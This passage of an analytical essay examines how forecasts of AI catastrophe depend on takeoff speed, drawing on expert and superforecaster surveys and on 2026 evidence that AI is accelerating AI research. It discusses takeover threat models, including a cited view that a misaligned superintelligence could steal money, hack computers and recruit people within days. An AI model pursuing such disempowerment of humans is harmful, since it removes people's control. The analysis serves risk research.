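Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and received 170 responses from about 550 people. They asked respondents to assume that AI would at some point be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 percent chance within 30 years. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe.

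The same people answered both questions, but Müller and Bostrom didn't compare each person's answers. They did publish the results by group.

| Group | Superintelligence within two years (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 5% | 8% |
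| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 6% |

The groups that thought a fast takeoff more likely also gave catastrophe a higher probability. That fits the pattern among the well-known forecasters, but there were only four groups, and they differed in other ways. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences that the two more worried groups attended, and one of those conferences was about the risks of AI. People there may have heard arguments for a fast takeoff together with arguments that alignment is difficult. A pattern across groups can also disappear or reverse among individuals within each group.

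A decade later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 15 percent of those contacted took part. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and about 300 people answered each takeoff question. These questions assumed that AI could already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

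The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions by then. Respondents also judged the argument that an intelligence explosion could occur, with AI doing nearly all research and making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was that this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

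Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in three ways, giving each version to different people. The median was 5 percent for AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and also 5 percent when the question added "within the next 100 years". It was 10 percent when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so this median should not be higher than the first. If wording can double the median, anyone comparing takeoff and extinction answers has to keep the wording fixed.

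The medians for takeoff and extinction can't show how much riskier respondents thought a fast takeoff would be, just as Christiano's two published probabilities couldn't.

AI researchers also disagree about whether faster progress is worse. When Grace and colleagues asked them what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one. This question doesn't directly measure how dangerous respondents think a fast takeoff would be, because someone could want faster progress now and still fear a fast takeoff later.

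### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Twenty-one superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) gave probabilities in 2023 for the six premises in Carlsmith's report. The table compares their medians with his original numbers. The last column applies the logarithmic method to the gap between the two products.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of the gap |
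|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | |
| Overall answer | About 5% | 1% | |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, so alignment's share is negative. Their total is lower because they expected misaligned AI to do less damage and thought that damage was very unlikely to grow until humanity lost power. The shares are rough, since the superforecasters' overall answer was about five times the product of their medians, but greater confidence in alignment still can't explain why they were less worried than Carlsmith.

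Takeoff speed could explain some of the difference between the superforecasters' 5 percent for disempowerment and Carlsmith's 40 percent, but both estimates combine fast and slow takeoffs.

Another of their answers suggests that they expected any catastrophe to take a long time. They gave a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that AI with general human-level ability arrives by 2070. Their 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 doesn't assume that powerful AI arrives, but dividing it by the 80 percent chance they gave of that happening by 2070 raises it only to about 1.3 percent. The two questions' conditions aren't identical, but much of the difference probably comes from the extra 130 years.

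Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-term questions. Their record on AI gives some support to his caution. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while AI experts expected 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

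### The same people on speed and risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

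At the start of the study, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.10 percent. By the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely several events related to a fast takeoff were, and how likely catastrophe would be if each one happened. They didn't ask for the probability of a fast takeoff itself. For each event, they used the answers to calculate the risk of catastrophe if it didn't happen. The table shows each group's medians.

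| Event | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain in AI efficiency by 2030 | Worried | 15% | 32% | 23% |
| | Skeptical | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| World output grows over 15% in some year by 2070 | Worried | 43% | 26% | 20% |
| | Skeptical | 2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Two AI disasters by 2030, the later one deadlier | Worried | 5% | 17% | 23% |
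| | Skeptical | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The event most like a fast takeoff is the sudden gain in efficiency, in which the computing power needed to match the best AI on a major benchmark falls by 99 percent within a month. Both groups tended to treat this as a sign that AI could improve itself. The worried group's estimate of the risk is 9 points higher if it happens, but ruling it out lowers their median only from 25 to 23 percent.

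As a reconstruction, suppose each group's medians on this event were one person's estimates. The skeptic's total risk of catastrophe would be 0.10 percent and the worried person's 24.4 percent. If the skeptic adopted only the worried person's 15 percent chance of a sudden gain, their total would rise to 0.13 percent. If the skeptic adopted the worried person's view of the risks first, their total would rise to 23.2 percent, and the higher chance of a sudden gain would then add 1.2 points. Different expectations about sudden gains therefore account for 0.1 to 5 percent of the gap, depending on which view changes first.

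That is a very small share, but the event is much narrower than a fast takeoff. AI could take off quickly after 2030, or through gains that don't show up on one benchmark in one month. The 23 percent risk without a sudden gain still includes the risk from those fast takeoffs.

Group medians are a poor substitute for comparing each person's answers, as the growth question shows. Six of the worried group's 11 members thought rapid growth would lower the risk, although the group's medians suggest it would raise it. One of the six, whom the researchers call Stella, put the risk at 1 percent with rapid growth and about 20 percent without it. The question counted only production under human control, so Stella took rapid growth as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI. Another member, called Vincent, put the risk at 60 percent with rapid growth and about 14 percent without it,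 because he thought economically useful AI and world-ending AI would have a lot in common.

Answers about warning shots were also unstable. When the worried participants spent about ten minutes on an early version of a question about the risk if two AI disasters happened, their median estimate was 37 percent. After about an hour on a more careful version, it was 17 percent. The higher estimate suggests that such disasters would be a sign of worse to come, and the lower one suggests that people would respond to them.

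Participants' expectations about what would happen after AI reached roughly human level are better evidence that takeoff mattered. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve slowly, and they thought society might decide against using powerful AI widely.

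The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists four key sources of disagreement: how long it will take for AI to be far beyond humans in all relevant fields, how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The institute doesn't say how much of the disagreement each accounts for. The first isn't purely a question of takeoff, because it also includes the wait for human-level AI.

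Part of the gap between the groups comes from the 2100 cutoff. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The worried group gave these a 35 percent chance before 2100, and the skeptics 7.6 percent. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40 and 30 percent. Someone who expects AI to overtake people slowly may give a low estimate for this century only because they expect the trouble later.

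### How often people argue about speed

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, on how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. The survey found two sets of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that it would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn it off. Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control.

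None of the nine statements is about takeoff speed, so Field's results can't show how much it matters. But Field chose the statements from the main objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, which suggests that takeoff speed wasn't one of them. Speed may still have influenced some answers, because it is easier to believe that people could turn off a misbehaving AI if they would have months to notice the problem.

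*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. It then compared arguments from opposite sides to find the underlying disagreements, those that would remain if everything else were settled. On average, 40 percent of these were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts and only 11 percent about values.

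Takeoff is prominent in one of their examples, which compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The analysis found seven points of disagreement. One was whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four others depended on that one. The remaining two were whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether people's record of developing defenses against new technologies applies when a failure can't be undone.

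Across the whole debate, 11 pessimistic arguments included the idea that technology will outpace human oversight, and another 14 relied on a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans. Optimists often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, a claim more about its timing than about the speed of takeoff.

These counts don't measure how much assumptions about takeoff change anyone's probability of catastrophe. Five of the seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy involve gradual progress, but it doesn't necessarily explain five sevenths of the gap between LeCun's near-zero estimate and Yampolskiy's 99 percent. If LeCun expected a sudden takeoff but still thought that good AI could contain bad AI, his estimate might barely move. People can also repeat an argument because it is easy to explain on a podcast, and leave their most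 important assumption unstated.

### The missing cross-tabulation

A cross-tabulation groups people by their answer to one question and compares their answers to another. The simplest useful one would compare estimates of catastrophe from people who think a fast takeoff is likely with estimates from people who don't. This comparison could overstate how much takeoff speed matters, because people who expect a fast takeoff often also think alignment is hard. The table shows an invented survey of 200 people.

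| Expected takeoff | View of alignment | People | Average estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Hard | 80 | 40% |
| Fast | Easy | 20 | 10% |
| Slow | Hard | 20 | 38% |
| Slow | Easy | 80 | 8% |

People who expect a fast takeoff put the chance of AI catastrophe at 34 percent on average, and people who expect a slow one put it at 14 percent. This 20-point difference shrinks to 2 points among people who agree about how hard alignment is, so surveys need to include questions about alignment too. The 2 points could still underestimate takeoff's effect if some people think alignment is hard *because* they expect little time to work on it.

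Existing data could support part of this comparison. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put their survey's anonymous raw answers online, so anyone with the file can check whether the people who expected a fast takeoff also expected catastrophe. But they didn't ask about alignment difficulty, and their respondents answered a decade before ChatGPT.

The survey by Grace and colleagues is more recent and much larger. Nearly all their respondents gave a probability for an extremely bad long-run outcome, so about 290 of the 298 people who answered the question about explosive progress within two years should have answered both questions. That is enough to detect even a fairly weak link between the two answers. Some respondents also rated how hard alignment is compared with other problems in AI, and 57 percent of them called it harder or much harder. The main results don't compare these answers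 person by person, which would require the individual responses.

Rosenberg and colleagues published their data and code, and their participants gave conditional estimates. But a correlation across all 22 people would be misleading, because the researchers chose two groups for their opposite views. Any belief more common in the worried group would correlate with a high estimate, whether or not it influenced that estimate.

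*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has since begun surveying repeatedly. One question offers slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. On average, panelists expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had been closest. That is a forecast of experts' opinions, not the probability of rapid progress. Rapid progress up to 2030 is also different from a fast takeoff, which might come later or not at all.

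A new survey could avoid most of these problems by asking each person to estimate the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, the risk of catastrophe if it does, and the risk if it lasts longer. If everyone used the same definitions and end date, the difference between a person's two risk estimates would show how much they think speed matters.

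## How much weight a fast takeoff should get

Two people who agree on how dangerous each kind of takeoff would be can still give very different estimates of catastrophe if they disagree about how likely a fast one is. Suppose both put the risk at 50 percent after a fast takeoff and 10 percent after a slow one. The table shows the total risk for three probabilities of a fast takeoff.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Points from fast takeoffs | Points from slow takeoffs | Total risk |
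|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 14% |
| 30% | 15 | 7 | 22% |
| 70% | 35 | 3 | 38% |

The two risks are 40 points apart, so every 10 points added to the chance of a fast takeoff add 4 points to the total risk. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 70 percent chance would report almost three times the total risk of someone who gives it 10 percent. Christiano's stated weight of about 30 percent corresponds to the middle row. Even if a fast takeoff were certain, the total would be only 50 percent with these risks.

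A lot of evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on how much weight a fast takeoff should get, but some of it is about how quickly AI's abilities improve, some is about how large the jumps in ability are, and some is about how quickly society changes.

### Gradualists who expect years of progress in months

AI progress since 2021 has mostly looked the way gradualists expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the company's best model could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later its models could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. Companies sold these systems to the public as they developed them, and no small team suddenly produced a superintelligence.

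Smooth AI progress so far is weaker evidence for a slow takeoff than it seems. In an online discussion, one participant who expects a fast takeoff admitted that the smoothness had mildly surprised them. But they said the argument had always been about what happens once AI is good enough to do AI research itself, and that few people had made strong predictions about the years before that.

Some gradualists' forecasts for that later stage are now hard to tell apart from forecasts of a fast takeoff. Davidson tried to work out the gradual view in detail in a 2023 model, which predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that superintelligence would follow within 1 to 12 months, because AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

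*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Davidson co-wrote it with others including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two months later, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

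None of these authors presents such a rapid takeoff as certain. A gradualist might call a takeoff slow because progress has no sudden jumps, while someone else calls the same takeoff fast because it takes only months. The first could then give a "fast takeoff" a probability of 10 percent and the second 70 percent, without disagreeing about what will happen.

### An economy that hasn't doubled yet

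Christiano's 2018 test gives another reason to reclassify some gradual forecasts as fast. Under that test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose AI makes world output double during 2030. For the takeoff to be slow, output would have to double over an earlier four-year period, no later than 2026 through 2029, which requires average growth of 19 percent a year. Growth could start lower and climb, for example from 8 percent in 2026 to 14, 22 and 34 percent in the next three years. But 2026 is almost over and the world economy normally grows by about 3 percent a year, so a forecast that output will double in 2030 probably counts as fast.

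Participants in several online discussions therefore argue that anyone who expects overwhelmingly powerful AI within a few years expects a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, no matter how smoothly AI improves. One said they would bet at two to one against his central predictions. Another recalled Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be fast if human-level AI arrived within ten years, and invited him to correct any mistake.

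One reply is that the test dates the takeoff by economic growth, which could come long after the AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a median of ten years between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. His median for AI surpassing the best humans is only four years, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading. In his most likely scenario, human-level AI arrives in 2031 and output doesn't rise sharply until the late 2030s or early 2040s. That leaves time for output to double over four years first, though he doesn't say whether it does.

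The answer also depends on what counts as output. In a comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano said that takeoff would probably be fast on some measures and slow on others, depending on how AI research is valued relative to other mental work. He thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely if accountants counted the full present value of that research. But research can be very valuable without changing anything outside the company that does it, so a takeoff that is slow in this sense might give the public little warning.

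Revenue gives some direct evidence on the economic side. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. In Christiano's simple model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year until it rivals human output. Growth could easily slow before then, and competition can hold prices far below what AI is worth to its users. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's larger share of the total, since its revenue has grown about tenfold a year. Even so, current growth points to a fast takeoff by the doubling test.

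Reclassifying a future as fast shouldn't by itself change anyone's estimate of catastrophe. In an invented example with the same risks as before, 100 futures are equally likely. Catastrophe follows in 15 of the 30 fast ones (50 percent) and 7 of the 70 slow ones (10 percent), for a total risk of 22 percent. If the forecaster then adopts the doubling test, and 40 of the slow futures, including 6 of the catastrophes, now count as fast, the risk after a fast takeoff becomes 21 in 70, or 30 percent, and the risk after a slow one becomes 1 in 30, or about 3 percent. The total is still 22 percent. A forecaster who raised the chance of a fast takeoff to 70 percent but kept the old risks of 50 and 10 percent would report 38 percent, an increase of 16 points due entirely to the change in definition.

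### How quickly AI is improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is the broadest measure of how fast AI's abilities are growing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI was doing little AI research at the time, so the speedup is not evidence of a feedback loop.

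Algorithms are also improving quickly. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that every 4.5 months, software improvements alone halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a roughly sixfold reduction each year. People made most of that progress, so it shows how fast the field was improving before AI could do much of the work.

The best evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Nearly all of that earlier period falls after the speedup Epoch AI found,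 so this would be a further acceleration.

METR's central estimate is that progress is now 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

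Even doubling the pace of progress would fall far short of an intelligence explosion. A year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace, whereas fitting a year's worth into about five weeks would take a tenfold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

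Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has also crossed a more serious threshold, "dramatic acceleration". The company's safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that each gain in speed helps to produce the next, which one measured doubling can't show.

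The companies' own numbers are more dramatic but harder to interpret. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's new code. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. But people still stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they chose what to research. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase by less than these figures.

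How much less weight a fast takeoff should get is uncertain. In a March 2026 poll, the median Anthropic researcher claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Redwood Research doubts this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that making researchers' labor five times as fast would be enough to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. If METR is right that the pace has already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, Redwood's guess looks closer than Anthropic's estimate.

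### Whether the loop would keep speeding up

Forecasts of the fastest takeoffs depend on what happens after AI can do all of AI research. Each improvement then adds AI labor for finding more improvements, but the next one is harder to find. Chan and colleagues call the balance between these two effects the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

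In their model, software quality *A* grows at a percentage rate proportional to

A^(λ − β)

λ measures how much extra research labor helps, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. Averaging earlier estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

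The central estimates of *r* for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain. The 90 percent intervals start at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so two of the three include values at which progress slows down. If *r* were 0.73 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take 21 percent longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about eight years.

The historical data may also make *r* look too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same period and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher.

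The calculation also ignores limits on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far extra research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their baseline model, labor easily makes up for the shortage, and an intelligence explosion is plausible. Their second model assumes that useful experiments must get bigger as the best AI systems do, and in it extra labor is almost useless without more computing power. The conclusion therefore depends on how large the experiments need to be, and nobody outside the companies has the information to determine that.

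Tasks that only people can do may also limit how fast a takeoff goes. If people did a tenth of the work on each project and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI were running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating two kinds of improvement separately. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labor for the same computing power, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A company could therefore have a huge AI workforce and still have to wait for people to make a few decisions.

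*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) argues that economic models of this kind overlook the generation time, which is the time it takes to go around the loop once. Some parts of the loop, such as rewriting the software that guides an AI agent, take seconds, but training a new model takes months and designing the next generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. Many economic models allow growth to head toward infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero, which he thinks is very unlikely.

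Ord finds it more plausible that progress would speed up as machines replace people, then continue at a steady, very high rate, and finally level off. That makes the most extreme version of a fast takeoff less likely, but the steady rate could still be far too fast for governments to keep up with. Chan and colleagues think AI doesn't yet contribute enough to research to set off an explosion, though the newest systems are probably getting close.

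### The size of the jumps

The largest recent candidate for a sudden jump is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, two months after the company's previous best model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and the earlier model at about 153, based on a graph. A gain of 8 points had previously taken about six months, so Mythos Preview would be four months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's estimate of the speedup implies 8.6 months of progress in two, which would put the model more than six months ahead.

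The article also gives two reasons the jump may be misleading. Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new class of larger models, so some of the gain may be a one-time effect of more computing power, and Anthropic's internal tests may overstate its own models' abilities. Even if the jump is as large as it appears, a lead of six months is tiny compared with AlphaZero's lead of about ten years over the earlier trend in Go. This is evidence against sudden leaps in general ability from language models so far.

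It is much weaker evidence against the fast takeoff that Byrnes expects from a different kind of AI. Greenblatt thinks developers would build a weaker version of any new approach first, and might combine it with language models, so progress could continue fairly smoothly from the old trend. He accepts that a big enough change could still make progress substantially faster.

A faster loop could also bring back large jumps without any new kind of AI. The longest training runs now take three months or more. If progress were ten times as fast and companies still needed three months to train each model, every new model would be two and a half years ahead of the last at today's pace. Ord lists this among the dangers of AI that improves AI, because society would lose the chance to learn from the failures of systems in between. But companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch,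 which would spread the gains over more steps.

### How quickly society would change

People can expect AI's abilities to improve quickly and still expect it to affect society slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on its capabilities, and they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

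Kapoor had earlier looked for common ground with *AI 2027*, which predicts a far more abrupt future. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agreed that AI will act mostly as a normal technology until something like strong general AI appears. They expected AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Two groups with very different views of takeoff therefore expect much the same few years before it, so we won't learn which group is right if those years go as predicted.

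Slow social change makes a takeoff safer only if AI can't do great harm before society changes. Participants in one online discussion disagreed about this. One thought a misaligned superintelligence would need at least a year of real-world experiments before it could manage without human factories and power grids, which would give people time to stop it. Another thought that within days or weeks it could steal money, hack most of the world's computers and get people to work for it. If the second is right, the economy could look normal until very late, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects.

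The speed of change also differs between fields. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer security, AI can speed up attack and defense alike. In biology, it could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In a case like this, slow institutions would delay protection as well as the benefits of AI.

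### Whether estimates of catastrophe have moved

The evidence from 2026 supports giving more weight to a takeoff in which AI research compresses years of progress into months. A forecaster who put that at 10 percent in 2021 has good reason to go higher, because AI now does a large share of AI research and the pace at one leading company has probably increased. The case for 70 percent is much weaker, because it depends on *r* staying above 1 and on computing power not limiting progress. The evidence gives little reason to put more weight on sudden leaps by a single system.

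So far, though, people have mostly reported changing their views on when powerful AI will arrive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's findings moved many people toward shorter timelines. He expects that if AI does improve itself this quickly, it will probably kill everyone, but he gives no number and doesn't say that he was more hopeful before.

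Garfinkel's earlier tenfold cut is the closest example of an estimate changing because of views on takeoff, though his views on alignment also contributed.

Alexander has kept his estimate at 20 percent, although he calls the speed of AI's self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He also says a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry. The teams differ in quality as well as time, so only part of the 20 points can come from speed.
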